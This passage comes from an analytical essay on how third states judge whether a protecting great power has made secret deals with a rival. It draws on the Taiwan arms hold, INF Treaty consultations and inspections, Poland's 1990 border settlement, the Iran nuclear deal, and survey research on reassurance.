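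A third interpretation does not require a secret agreement. Analysts quoted in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) thought Washington might delay the arms package because Trump and Xi were due to meet twice more that year. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute took a similar view after Shenzhen. In Fakti.bg's *Expert*, he doubted that the two leaders had reached any agreement on Taiwan and thought an arms announcement might follow the G20 summit in Florida in December.

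Taiwan can't easily tell from the delay alone whether the president has made a secret deal or is keeping his options open to bargain. Suppose Taiwan initially thinks there is a 20% chance that he secretly promised to withhold the arms. If he did, the package would certainly still be on hold in early December, but a president who was only bargaining would be 80% likely to hold it until then. The delay therefore raises the probability of a secret promise only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 24%. If the hold lasted well beyond the G20, when a president who was only bargaining might be just 30% likely to continue it, the probability would rise to about 45%.

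The length of the delay matters more for Taiwan's defense than the reason for it, because Taiwan lacks the Patriot missiles whether Trump promised Xi to withhold them or is simply waiting.

### A higher price, but no obligation

Publication gave Taiwan's supporters a text to quote. Wicker invoked Reagan's position that Washington would not consult Beijing on arms sales. In June, seven Democratic senators, including Shaheen and Duckworth, cited both the Act and the assurances in a statement calling for the sale. In September, four Republican senators also urged Trump to release the package. DeSombre's testimony is further evidence that abandoning the assurances would be politically harmful, because he argued that the administration was keeping them when he could have said that they had lapsed.

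It is hard to say how much of this effect came from the declassified cables. Congress has passed 11 laws since 2017 that mention the assurances, four of them before the cables came out. Members could already cite Holdridge's testimony, and many would have defended the sale because of the Act alone.

By December, Trump had accepted the consequences of the hold, whatever they were, for more than six months. He had announced it himself, so nobody had to expose it. But his officials could use the wording of the 1982 assurances to deny that he had broken any promise, which made it harder for critics to penalize him.

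The assurances also did not legally bind later presidents. Reagan's memorandum was an instruction to his own cabinet, and a successor can replace it even though Reagan called its rule permanent. Eight of the 11 laws express only the "sense of Congress," which imposes no duty. The other three declare it national policy to reinforce or enforce American commitments to Taiwan, but they do not settle which of the assurances apply to the future. In November Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, acknowledged in NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump* that the timing of the arms deal was "very much up to" the president.

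A bill called the Six Assurances to Taiwan Act would go further by combining the three versions into one text and letting Congress review any move to pause or end arms sales to Taiwan, or to negotiate with China about them. The combined text would keep four of the six items in the past tense, so any limits on future policy would come mainly from the review procedure. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress opens on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

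## When have third states been able to check a great-power agreement themselves?

None of the third states discussed below sent its own inspectors to check both powers, but several came close. In the 1980s, the West European governments that hosted American nuclear missiles followed the talks on removing them, and their officials later accompanied the Soviet inspectors who came to verify the removal. Poland joined the 1990 talks on German unification when they dealt with its border. Israel and the Arab states of the Persian Gulf were not included in the negotiations for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, but they could read the main text and the inspectors' findings. The European hosts and Poland got most of the reassurance they wanted, while Israel and the Gulf states did not.

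### How NATO followed the missile talks

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach most West European capitals. Washington did not find it particularly threatening, according to *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012). But the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned in 1977 that it was adding to the Soviet advantage in Europe just as the superpowers were about to agree on parity in their longest-range weapons. In December 1979 NATO decided that the United States would negotiate with Moscow over intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) while preparing to place 572 new missiles in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. West Germany had insisted that other allies take missiles too, because it did not want to be the only target.

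Only the United States and the Soviet Union took part in the talks, so NATO had its Special Consultative Group follow them. Allied officials met there under an American chairman, heard how the talks were going and discussed what the United States should propose next. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Allies Endorse U.S. Plan for Limits on Missiles in Europe* reported, for example, that in December 1985 the group endorsed a plan to limit each side to 140 launchers in Europe. American negotiators also briefed governments in allied capitals.

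Bohlen and colleagues, all former American officials, call the US positions "very much a collaborative product." Canadian diplomats at NATO were less impressed. In cables from February 1986, summarized in the Wilson Center's *Brussels–NATO (BNATO) to Department of External Affairs (Canada), 'Alliance Problems Over INF'* (1986), they reported that the group heard about a new American position right before the negotiators presented it to the Soviets. Both accounts may be accurate. The allies had helped set the main principles in 1979, including equal limits and adequate verification, but a briefing so late left them little time to change the proposal's details.

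The group also could not discuss what its American members did not know. In 1982, during a walk in the woods, the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, suggested a compromise to his Soviet counterpart without authorization. It would have cancelled the Pershing II, the faster of the two planned American missiles. Neither capital took up the idea, but the episode shows that a negotiator could propose giving up a planned missile before any ally had a chance to object.

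The allies had the most influence in 1987, when the Soviet Union offered to eliminate shorter-range missiles as well. Some analysts feared that removing another class of American weapons would weaken the link between Europe's defense and the nuclear forces based in the United States. The United States was willing to refuse, but then the Europeans would have had to accept new American missiles to match the Soviet ones. They had just been through years of mass protests over the first deployment, and NATO accepted the Soviet offer in June.

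Moscow then demanded that West Germany give up its 72 Pershing IA missiles. German forces operated the missiles, and the Americans kept the warheads. Turkey had held its Jupiters under a similar arrangement in 1962, when Washington secretly traded them away. This time, American negotiators refused to include an ally's weapons in a treaty between the superpowers. In August, Chancellor Helmut Kohl announced that West Germany would scrap the Pershings itself. He acted under Soviet pressure and could hardly have defended keeping the only such missiles in NATO, but he knew what West Germany was giving up and what it would get in return.

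Japan had no seat in the group, although the SS-20 could reach it too. Japanese officials objected when the Soviet Union proposed to keep some of the missiles in Asia, because Europe would then be safer while Japan remained under threat. The United States had argued from the start for worldwide limits, partly because the missiles were mobile. In July 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to give them up everywhere. Japan got what it wanted without taking part in NATO's consultations, which suggests that American interests mattered at least as much as the consultations did.

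### What the allies learned after Reykjavik

In October 1986 President Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev had met in Reykjavik, Iceland. Officials normally settle the results of such summits in advance, but they had agreed on nothing before this one. On the eve of the meeting the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told Reagan that INF offered the best prospect of an agreement. The two leaders went much further and discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles within ten years, and even all nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine Reagan's missile defense program to laboratory research.

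A news blackout covered the discussions, and afterward American officials gave competing accounts. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Selections from MT's files as Prime Minister, 1986-88* describes even close allies as feeling "blind-sided," Thatcher most of all. Britain was buying American Trident ballistic missiles for its own nuclear force, so a ban on such missiles would have put its defense plans in doubt.

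Thatcher telephoned Reagan to find out what he had offered. According to the British record of the call, he said he had proposed eliminating all American and Soviet nuclear weapons over ten years. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *No.10 record of conversation (MT-Reagan phone call on Reykjavik summit)* (2015) finds the British record impossible to reconcile with the American one. A British government paper, described in NonPro Archive's *Pages 233-235 from FCO 82-1724* (2023), suggested waiting for a briefing by Secretary of State George Shultz before reacting. Thatcher was also due to meet Viktor Karpov, who led the Soviet delegation at the Geneva arms talks, so Britain could at least hear from both sides.

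The leaders signed no agreement at Reykjavik, so the allies lost nothing. The summit even helped produce the treaty that most allies later welcomed, because Gorbachev offered there to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe. But it showed that years of regular consultation could not protect allies from what leaders might improvise over a weekend. The conflict between the records does not mean that anyone intended to deceive. The Americans who had been in Reykjavik disagreed among themselves about what had happened, so even an ally with full access to them might have been left unsure.

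### Soviet inspectors on allied soil

On December 8, 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each power could inspect the other's sites, including those in allied countries. A treaty between two states cannot oblige a third, such as Belgium, to admit Soviet inspectors, so on December 11 the United States signed a separate agreement with the five host countries. The Soviet Union made similar arrangements with East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where it kept shorter-range missiles.

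The text of the agreement with the five hosts, which the U.S. Department of Defense publishes as *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*, combines with the treaty's rules to produce a tight schedule. A short-notice inspection of an American base in Europe worked as follows:

1. The Soviet Union announced the visit at least 16 hours before its inspectors landed. The Americans passed the inspectors' names and flight plan to the host government, which had 90 minutes to approve the flight.
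2. At the airport, host officials could examine the inspectors' equipment together with the Americans. They impounded anything that had no connection with the inspection.
3. Between 4 and 24 hours after landing, the inspectors named the site they wanted to see. The Americans then had one hour to stop any missiles from leaving it, and the inspectors had to arrive within nine hours.
4. Up to ten inspectors had 24 hours to search the site. They could look into any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned missile. If something remained unclear, the Americans had to photograph it.
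5. The inspectors gave their escorts a written report, and the host government could ask the Americans for a briefing.

A host could nominate its own officials as escorts and could object to inspectors who had committed crimes or whom it had once expelled. It also had a limited veto, since the United States promised not to propose or accept any change to the inspection rules that directly affected the hosts' rights or interests unless they expressly agreed. This ruled out one kind of side deal, but only about inspections.

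According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, inspectors visited every declared base and support facility except the production plants in July and August 1988, to check the lists that the two powers had exchanged. By the end of May 1991, the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, while American teams had carried out more than 400 inspections and Soviet teams 230. Inspectors from each side also lived outside one of the other's missile factories and checked vehicles as they left. The German armed forces counted 74 inspections at 12 sites in Germany between 1989 and 1998.

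The quota of short-notice visits was 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. If the Soviet Union had hidden a missile at one of its 130 declared sites and the Americans had picked 20 sites at random each year, they would have had about a 15% chance of visiting the right site in any one year, and about 39% over three years. Real inspectors did better by concentrating on suspicious places, such as former SS-20 bases that now held a similar-looking missile with a longer range. But they could visit only the declared sites, and the two powers had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to find anything elsewhere.

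The host governments saw only part of the inspections. Their officials watched Soviet inspectors check American missiles, but only Americans could inspect the missiles that threatened Western Europe, which were in the Soviet Union and on its allies' territory. The inspectors only recorded facts, and Washington and Moscow judged whether anyone had broken the treaty. The Europeans therefore depended on the United States for the findings they most needed. They had fairly good reason to trust those findings, because the United States had little to gain from overlooking a Soviet missile.

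The exchange of data also gave West Germany, an American ally, information about the missiles on its own soil. NATO had planned for 108 Pershing IIs there, but the figures the United States gave Moscow listed 120 at operational bases and 12 more in other facilities. Richter attributes the difference to reserves and spare missiles, but it still caused some concern in the West German government.

Inspections could show that the missiles were gone, but some allies worried about losing them. Barton, in *"The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies"?*, writes that Britain had deep misgivings about the American proposal from the beginning. If the missiles tied the United States to Europe's defense, each verified elimination weakened that tie. To reassure these allies, Washington had to rely on its other forces in Europe and its long-range weapons at home. Bohlen and colleagues think long-range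 weapons gave both powers the confidence to make such large cuts.

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on May 31, 2001. After 2014, when the United States and Russia accused each other of breaking the treaty, neither could send inspectors to settle the question. According to NATO's *The INF Treaty* (2019), the allies agreed with the American finding that a new Russian missile, the 9M729, violated the treaty. But they had to judge from intelligence, much of it presumably American. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

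### Poland and the German border

Poland's western border follows the rivers Oder and Neisse. In 1945 the victorious powers put the former German land east of this line under Polish administration, as compensation for territory the Soviet Union had taken from Poland in the east. They left formally settling the border to a peace treaty that was never concluded. East Germany accepted the line in 1950 and West Germany in 1970, but West German lawyers argued that neither state could bind a future united Germany.

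The question became urgent when the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. Kohl's plan for unification, announced later that month, did not mention the border. He then gave general assurances that Germany had no wish to change it, but refused to conclude a treaty before unification because only a united Germany would have the authority. In March 1990 he briefly tied a treaty to a Polish promise not to claim reparations. Many observers thought he was trying to keep the votes of Germans whose families had fled or been forced out of the lost territories.

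Kohl's legal argument, that he could not yet sign for a united Germany, had some force. But it was also the best reason for Poland not to rely on his word, because it meant he could not make promises for a united Germany either. Nixon's letters to Thieu had the same weakness. In June both German parliaments passed resolutions confirming the border, which made a change of policy less likely but did not legally bind the state that was about to replace the two Germanys.

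The Polish government wanted more than this. In a negotiating position now in the Swiss Dodis collection, it accepted the Germans' right to unite, provided the border stayed where it was. It also turned to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which still held rights over Germany from the war. France gave it the most open support, and on March 9 President François Mitterrand held a joint press conference with Poland's leaders in Paris.

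Five days later the four powers and the two Germanys held the first of their "two-plus-four" meetings on unification. They agreed to invite Poland whenever they discussed the border, and to keep the details of their meetings private (Los Angeles Times' *Poland to Be Invited to German Border Talks* (1990)). Without the invitation, Poland would have had to rely on what others chose to tell it.

Poland did not get everything it asked for. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Plus Four Plus Poles* (1990), it wanted the four powers to keep their rights over Germany until a border treaty was in force, but none of them supported this because it could have delayed unification by months. Poland also had no part in the July 16 agreement between Kohl and Gorbachev, which cleared the way for a united Germany to belong to NATO.

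Poland's foreign minister, Krzysztof Skubiszewski, joined the other six in Paris the next day. They agreed that a united Germany would consist of West Germany, East Germany and Berlin, "no more and no less," as the American secretary of state, James Baker, put it. Skubiszewski told reporters that "the border has been confirmed." He had heard the commitment directly from both German governments, in front of the four powers, so nobody could later give Poland a different account of it. If Germany broke the commitment, it would also be breaking its word to the four powers.

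The participants then turned this political commitment into law. The settlement that the six signed in Moscow on September 12 required Germany to confirm the border in a binding treaty with Poland, to renounce all territorial claims, and to keep nothing in its constitution that contradicted this. Germany united on October 3. On November 8 Kohl met the Polish prime minister, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, to discuss the remaining treaties, and Skubiszewski's memorandum, *Urgent Note Concerning the Talks* (2019), records what they arranged. The two countries signed the border treaty on November 14, and it came into force in January 1992.

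Poland bore some risk in the meantime, because the four powers had suspended their rights on the day of unification, six weeks before Germany signed the border treaty. But Germany now had both the authority to bind itself and an obligation to do so. Poland needed no inspectors afterward, because a state cannot secretly move a border. A future German government might still break the treaty, but it could no longer claim that the border question had never been settled.

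### What inspectors could and could not tell Iran's neighbors

The Iran nuclear deal of July 14, 2015, limited Iran's uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, and lifted many sanctions in return. Iran negotiated it with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The talks did not include Israel or the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), among them Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

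The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had taken the steps the 2015 nuclear deal required before sanctions were due to end. The agency then found in its regular reports that Iran stayed within the main limits on enrichment until mid-2019, a year after President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal. Iran slightly exceeded its limit for heavy water twice in 2016. Israel and the Gulf states therefore had evidence about Iran's declared program from inspectors who answered to neither the United States nor Iran.

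The agency was also investigating whether Iran had worked on nuclear weapons in the past, and had made two confidential arrangements with Iran for that investigation, one of them about Parchin, a military site. American officials said the agency had told them what the arrangements contained, but that they did not have copies. In September 2015 the agency's director, Yukiya Amano, disclosed that Iranian technicians had taken samples at Parchin without agency inspectors present. He said the agency's monitoring made the samples reliable, while critics replied that Iran was inspecting itself.

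In May 2015, before the deal existed, Congress tried to prevent such gaps. Its *114th Congress Public Law 17* gave the president five days to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran, "including all related materials and annexes," along with an assessment of how well the United States could verify it. The law also covered non-binding commitments and side agreements, which the Case-Zablocki Act did not at the time. Because the deal came in July, Congress had 60 days to review it instead of the usual 30.

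President Barack Obama sent the documents on July 19, without the two confidential arrangements. To calculate the deadlines, the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* (2015) had to assume that the package was complete, and it noted that others had questioned this. A Senate resolution, reproduced by Legilist, argued that the review period had never begun because the president had withheld "side agreements." The House passed a resolution with a similar complaint, but the deal went ahead.

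The omission was weak evidence that the arrangements contained anything damaging, because the IAEA also keeps its detailed arrangements with other states confidential and would have withheld harmless ones too. But this did not help a neighboring state that wanted to know whether it had seen everything, and Congress could not help either. The law applied to the president, who did not have the papers, and the United States did not control the IAEA, which did.

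Israel used its own intelligence operation to check on the Iran nuclear deal. In January 2018 its agents removed a large archive on Iran's past weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented parts of it in April. The files did not show that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits on enrichment, but IAEA inspectors later found uranium particles at an undeclared site that Israel had publicly identified. The agency's reports on declared sites could therefore be accurate even though its knowledge of Iran's nuclear history was incomplete. Few third states could run such an operation, and Israel could use the results to embarrass Iran more easily than to change the deal.

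### The assurances at Camp David

The Gulf monarchies feared that Iran would use the money it regained to give more support to its allies in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Lebanon, according to the Doha Institute's *What the US Gulf Camp David Summit Achieved*. They also feared that the United States would retreat from the region. Obama therefore invited them to Camp David in May 2015, two months before the deal, but four of the six heads of state did not come.

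Obama promised that the United States "will stand by our GCC partners against external attack," the Daily Sabah's *Obama, Gulf nations agree to boost defense ties* (2015) reported. In a joint statement, the United States and the GCC states also promised to counter Iran's destabilizing activities in the region. Ibishblog's *Narrowing the Gulf* (2015) described this as a clear renewal of the American commitment to Gulf security. CSIS's *More than Keeping Up the Facade* called the statement an "almost ritual reiteration" of the partnership, but said it made clear that Washington would not drop its Arab partners for Iran.

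Even a fully credible promise would have addressed only part of the Gulf governments' fear. Obama's clearest promise covered an attack from outside, but these governments worried mainly that Iran could strengthen militias and friendly regimes without invading anyone. The promise to counter these activities was vaguer, so it would have been hard to tell whether the United States had broken it.

Inspections could not close this gap either, because most of what the neighbors feared lay outside the deal or beyond its term:

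- The limits on Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were to begin to ease after about ten years, and those on its stockpile and level of enrichment after 15. An inspector could weigh the uranium that Iran had in 2017 but could not know what it would do in 2031. Netanyahu made this one of his main objections.
- The deal did not limit ballistic missiles. A UN resolution that accompanied it only called on Iran not to work on missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons.
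- Iran's support for armed groups was not part of the deal, so Iran could comply in full while doing more of it.

A favorable report could even make Iran's neighbors more anxious. As long as Iran complied, it kept its sanctions relief, and the limits on its nuclear program came closer to their end. When inspectors found that Iran was complying, they therefore confirmed to Gulf governments that Iran would keep receiving the money those governments were worried about.

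### Shared aims or disclosure?

Shared aims may explain how these cases turned out, with disclosure making little difference. The United States and its European allies both wanted the SS-20s gone, and nobody in the Paris talks wanted to move Poland's border. But the Obama administration was prepared to settle for limits on Iran's nuclear program, while Israel and the Gulf states wanted Iran weaker in general. Disclosure may also result partly from shared aims, because a great power has less to lose by opening its talks to a third state that agrees with it.

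The table separates the two explanations as far as the cases allow. It lists the shorter-range missiles and Reykjavik separately from the main INF talks because the allies' interests or access differed.

| Case | Did the third state share the great power's aims? | Could it influence the terms before they were final? | Did its fears subside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
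| Shorter-range missiles, 1987 | In part | Yes | In part |
| Reykjavik, 1986 | On INF, but not on abolishing nuclear weapons | No | No |
| Polish border, 1990 | On the border, but not on the timing | Yes, on the border | Mostly |
| Iran deal, 2015 | Only on preventing an Iranian bomb | Very little | No |

Five cases are too few to settle the matter, especially as the last two columns depend on judgment. Still, shared aims seem to explain more about whether the fears subsided than being able to check the agreement does. If Israel had read every confidential arrangement and sent its own inspectors to Parchin, it would still have objected to the expiry dates. Reading the deal probably sharpened the disagreement, because the text confirmed that the deal left out missiles.

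A third state needs some way of finding out whether its protector shares its aims. Without one, it can quickly lose confidence, as Britain did after the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Reagan had not turned against Britain, but Thatcher could not establish what he had offered. The comparison with the 1987 INF Treaty is imperfect, since abolishing nuclear weapons would have hurt Britain in a way that removing the SS-20s did not. The treaty's terms on shorter-range missiles are a better test, because some Europeans disliked them, but their governments had seen the alternatives and accepted them.

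Third states' influence over the terms may matter more than either explanation implies. The European hosts could have refused the American missiles, which would have left Washington with little to trade. Bohlen and colleagues doubt that the talks could have succeeded without close consultation. Poland had French support, and the four powers wanted a settlement that Germany's neighbors would accept. Israel and the Gulf states could lobby Congress and ask for weapons, but Washington and Tehran did not need their consent for the deal.

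## What do surveys and alliance data show about reassurance?

Surveys suggest that a protector's words reassure allied publics more than signaling theory implies. They also suggest that people who fear abandonment feel safer when their protector walks away from a deal with the adversary. But surveys measure how safe people feel, which may differ from how safe they are.

Four recent studies examine how the United States reassures foreign publics. Sukin and Lanoszka (2024), in *Credibility in crises*, and Suh (2025), in *Reassuring allies in times of crisis*, ran survey experiments, which vary what respondents read and compare their answers. Hata, Iida and colleagues (2023), in *Does a patron state's hardline posture reassure the public*, surveyed Japanese voters before and after the 2019 summit in Hanoi, where President Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un failed to reach an agreement. In *Winning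 hearts and minds?* (2025), Lauren Sukin and other colleagues examined reactions to American policy after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Their survey had 27,250 respondents, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *How did the U.S. reassure the public during the Russo-Ukrainian war?*

| Study | Respondents | Design | What the study measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sukin and Lanoszka | Citizens of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania, March 2022 | Experiment | Views of military deployments, summits, economic sanctions and public reaffirmations of security guarantees | Respondents preferred sanctions and public statements |
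| Suh | South Korean citizens | Experiment | How safe South Korea seemed from North Korean attack | Conventional signals, nuclear signals and statements of support made people feel safer, but American proposals to North Korea did not |
| Hata and colleagues | Japanese voters | Online surveys before and after the Hanoi summit | How threatened people felt | People felt less threatened afterward, especially those who feared abandonment |
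| *Winning hearts and minds?* | People in 24 countries on six continents | Observational survey | Reactions to early American efforts to reassure allies and partners | American restraint reassured people |

### Why words might work

Scholars of security usually value military capabilities and dismiss public reaffirmations as empty talk. The respondents in the five European countries disagreed, partly because statements and sanctions carry less risk of escalation. They could prefer a statement without finding it more believable than a deployment. Someone in Tallinn, for example, might prefer a statement because it is less likely to provoke Russia, and still think a brigade would protect her better in a war. All five countries also belonged to NATO, so an American reaffirmation repeated a treaty commitment.

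Suh's experiment provides stronger evidence that words reassure, because it measured how safe people felt. Words may reassure because people expect a protector to speak up in a crisis and would find its silence alarming. A statement of support could then calm them even if nearly every protector would make it.

Neither experiment tested a protector's denial of a secret deal. A promise to help against an attacker discourages an attack, which can protect the ally even if the protector has private doubts, but a false denial of a secret deal gives the third state no such protection.

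Greater confidence can harm a third state if its protector is unfaithful. In the earlier example, 30 of every 100 great powers were unfaithful. If a third state loses 1 by hedging and 5 by being abandoned unprepared, one that always hedges loses 1. One that believes every promise and never hedges loses 1.5 on average, so it would do better to stay suspicious. If it could find out whether a deal existed and hedge only when one did, it would lose 0.3 on average. A survey that measured only confidence would record the promise as a success when the third state believed it and never hedged, even though that state's average loss is the highest of the three.

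### Firmness, restraint and the Hanoi summit

The survey in 24 countries found that American restraint reassured people, although many scholars hold that a great power reassures other states by showing resolve. The paper links these reactions partly to people's existing beliefs about the use of force. The survey was not an experiment, and all the respondents had seen the same American policy, so their answers cannot show how they would have reacted if the United States had fought Russia directly.

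The surveys around the Hanoi summit seem to show the opposite, since Japanese voters felt safer after Trump refused to compromise. Snyder's distinction between abandonment and entrapment can reconcile the two results. In 2022 many people had reason to fear that the war in Ukraine would spread, and American restraint made that less likely. In 2019 a deal might have removed the North Korean missiles that could reach the United States while leaving those that could reach Japan. Hata and colleagues had predicted that firmness would reassure an ally that fears abandonment more than entrapment, with the largest effect on the individuals who feared abandonment most.

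Of the four studies, this one comes closest to the problem of a third state, because the protector really was bargaining with an adversary. But the researchers could not randomly assign which voters experienced a successful summit, so other news between the two surveys may have affected the answers. The larger drop among people who feared abandonment makes this less likely, but those people may also have started out more anxious and had more room to calm down. The surveys also measured how threatened people felt, which depends on North Korea as well as on trust in Washington.

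Japanese voters could also see that the two leaders had gone home without an agreement, so they did not have to take Trump's word for it. They could not rule out a private understanding, but the result is still better evidence about the effect of an observed outcome than of a promise. It is also of little use to a great power that wants both a deal with its rival and a calm ally, because the failure of the talks reassured people.

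Suh tested American diplomacy toward North Korea and found that it did not make South Koreans feel safer, but this does not show that diplomacy frightened them. An average effect near zero could also result from opposite reactions cancelling out, because South Koreans disagree about how to deal with the North.

There is some evidence that South Koreans' politics affects how they interpret American signals. Yu and Yang (2025) analyzed how South Korea's major media outlets and political elites described the American nuclear umbrella and the deployment of THAAD, an American missile defense system, and found that these costly signals were less likely to reassure progressives. A protector could therefore spend a great deal on a deployment that reassures one South Korean government and worries the next. Political bias might also distort reactions to a disclosed text, but opponents would at least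 be arguing over the same words.

In 2026 Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin reported that polarization among the American public also undermines foreign trust in the United States, whichever party holds the White House or Congress. Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data* describes this as their key finding. Foreign publics may reason that a promise from one party will not bind the other, which was roughly Thieu's problem with Congress in 1973. If so, a president can't restore their trust just by making a firmer promise or releasing the text of an agreement.

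### What breaking an assurance costs

A promise constrains a leader only if someone will penalize the leader for breaking it. In *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, Takei (2025) tested whether outside observers would stop believing a state that broke a commitment to peace. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read a scenario set in a future year in which either China or Japan announced a massive military buildup. Some also read that the buildup departed from China's earlier commitment to a "peaceful rise" or Japan's to military restraint. All participants then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

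Learning of the broken commitment lowered China's average rating by 0.40 points and the share of respondents who said they would probably believe China by 18 percentage points. Japan's average fell by much less, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share who would probably believe Japan fell by 5 percentage points, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Every respondent had read about a buildup, so the differences come from the broken commitment, not the buildup.

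An earlier American experiment, by Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro, found a drop of about 0.30 points on a five-point scale when respondents learned that China had broken past commitments. Takei notes that the broken commitments in that experiment came with more aggressive behavior, so some of the drop may have been a reaction to the aggression.

Takei explains the gap between China and Japan by arguing that people tend to blame a rival's bad behavior on its character and an ally's on its circumstances. This is discouraging for a third state that hopes its protector's other allies will punish a betrayal, because they may look for excuses. But American respondents could also have seen Japanese rearmament as good for the United States. Allies would have less reason to welcome their protector trading one of them away, unless they wanted the concession themselves.

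The penalty also looks smaller when observers are asked what they would do. Takei asked about support for the country's change of policy, willingness to work with its government, trust in that government and trust in its citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons, four for each of two countries, showed a significant drop. Respondents trusted both governments less, but their willingness to work with either did not change significantly. These measures also gave no evidence that China was penalized more than Japan. If other states doubt the great power's next promise but go on trading and training with it, the loss that is supposed to deter betrayal may be small.

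The evidence on voters at home is mixed. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues asked how Americans would react if a president promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it. Takei reports that respondents disapproved more of a president who broke the promise, and Quek likewise found in a 2017 experiment that people punish a leader for violating a commitment to peace. But Takei and Phil Paolino did not find the same penalty in their replication of the Levy study, published in 2023.

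These experiments all concern leaders who break a promise of peace or restraint. A president who trades away an ally's interests may be able to present the deal as a way to avoid war, and voters who would punish a leader for entering a conflict might then reward that president. Even firm evidence that voters punish leaders for breaking promises of peace would therefore not apply directly to a side deal.

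### Secret alliances

Public surveys provide little evidence about private assurances, because voters rarely hear of them. Turkey's prime minister and Thieu had to judge messages that their citizens could not read. Takei also leaves open whether public assurances are more credible than private ones. Research on secret alliances comes closer to what governments hide from one another, although it studies pacts, not survey answers.

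Raymond Kuo's *Secrecy among Friends* (2020) emphasizes that states may keep an alliance secret from their friends as well as their enemies. In his account, an ally needs to know where it ranks among its partner's commitments. A promise of help is worth less if the partner has promised someone else more, and the ally cannot tell this from its own treaty.

Suppose a great power would honor its promise to a third state 90% of the time when it has no other war to fight. It has also made a commitment elsewhere, it can fight only one war at a time, and there is a 30% chance that both wars would come at once. The third state can count on help 90% of the time if it ranks above the other commitment, but only 63% of the time if it ranks below. A third state that considers both rankings equally likely would estimate 76.5%, and would hedge if it needed 80% confidence. A great power that does rank the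 third state first could stop the hedging by proving it.

That proof would have to cover more than the great power's agreement with the rival. In 1887 Germany secretly agreed with Russia that each would usually stay neutral if the other went to war with a third great power, and promised to support Russian influence in Bulgaria. Austria-Hungary had been Germany's ally since 1879 and was competing with Russia in the Balkans. The neutrality promise did not apply if Russia attacked Austria-Hungary, so Germany could argue that it had honored that alliance. But Austria-Hungary could not have learned from its own treaty with Germany how far Germany would support it against Russia in Bulgaria.

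Secret pacts can also make war more likely. In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used secret alliances to study how states behave when they have different information about who would win a war. They found that secret alliances were associated with a higher risk of conflict. A state with a hidden ally expects to do better in a war than its opponent thinks it will, so both may expect to gain from fighting.

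In a hypothetical example, two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 8 in value by going to war. One has a secret ally that raises its chance of winning to 70%, but its opponent believes the chance is 50%. The state with the ally expects 62 from fighting, so it will not accept less. Its opponent expects 42 and will concede at most 58, so they fight. If the opponent knew about the ally, it would expect only 22 from war and would concede up to 78. Both states would then prefer a settlement that gave the state with the ally between 62 and 78.

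The finding suggests that a secret promise of protection has drawbacks for the third state that receives it. The promise may help once a war starts, but it cannot deter a rival that does not know about it. It may also make the third state bargain harder than the rival expects. However, states that already expect a war have more reason to seek secret allies, so the danger that led to the alliance may explain part of the association.

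### An experiment on promises and disclosure

None of the surveys above compares a bare promise with a verified disclosure. Researchers could do this by asking people in South Korea, Japan and Poland to imagine that the United States had reached an agreement with their country's main adversary. Each respondent would read one of five versions of what happened next:

- The United States says nothing about a side deal.
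- It publicly promises that there is none.
- It makes the promise and publishes the main agreement.
- It makes the promise and publishes the agreement, and inspectors with access to both governments' records report that they found nothing missing.
- It makes the promise but refuses to publish the agreement.

The published agreement should be fairly harmless and identical in both versions that include it. Otherwise the experiment could not separate people's reactions to disclosure from their reactions to bad terms. A further set of versions could use a harmful agreement, since disclosing bad terms ought to lower confidence.

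Respondents would estimate the chances that a secret deal exists, that the United States is now keeping to the published terms, and that it would defend their country in ten years. They would also say whether their government should hedge, for example by building nuclear weapons. If the theory of cheap talk describes how people think, the bare promise should reassure respondents no more than silence does. If people reason as Grossman and Milgrom's buyers do, the refusal to publish should make them more suspicious. The inspectors' report should change estimates of a secret deal far more than estimates of what the United States will do in ten years.

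Takei calculated that detecting a small effect requires about 392 people in each group, so five versions would need about 1,960 respondents per country. A second survey some weeks later could tell a random half of them that a side letter had been discovered. This would show how long any reassurance lasted and whether people punish a betrayal more severely after a formal check. Researchers should also survey legislators, as Yarhi-Milo and her colleagues did in Israel, and defense officials, because both groups know more than the public and make the decisions.

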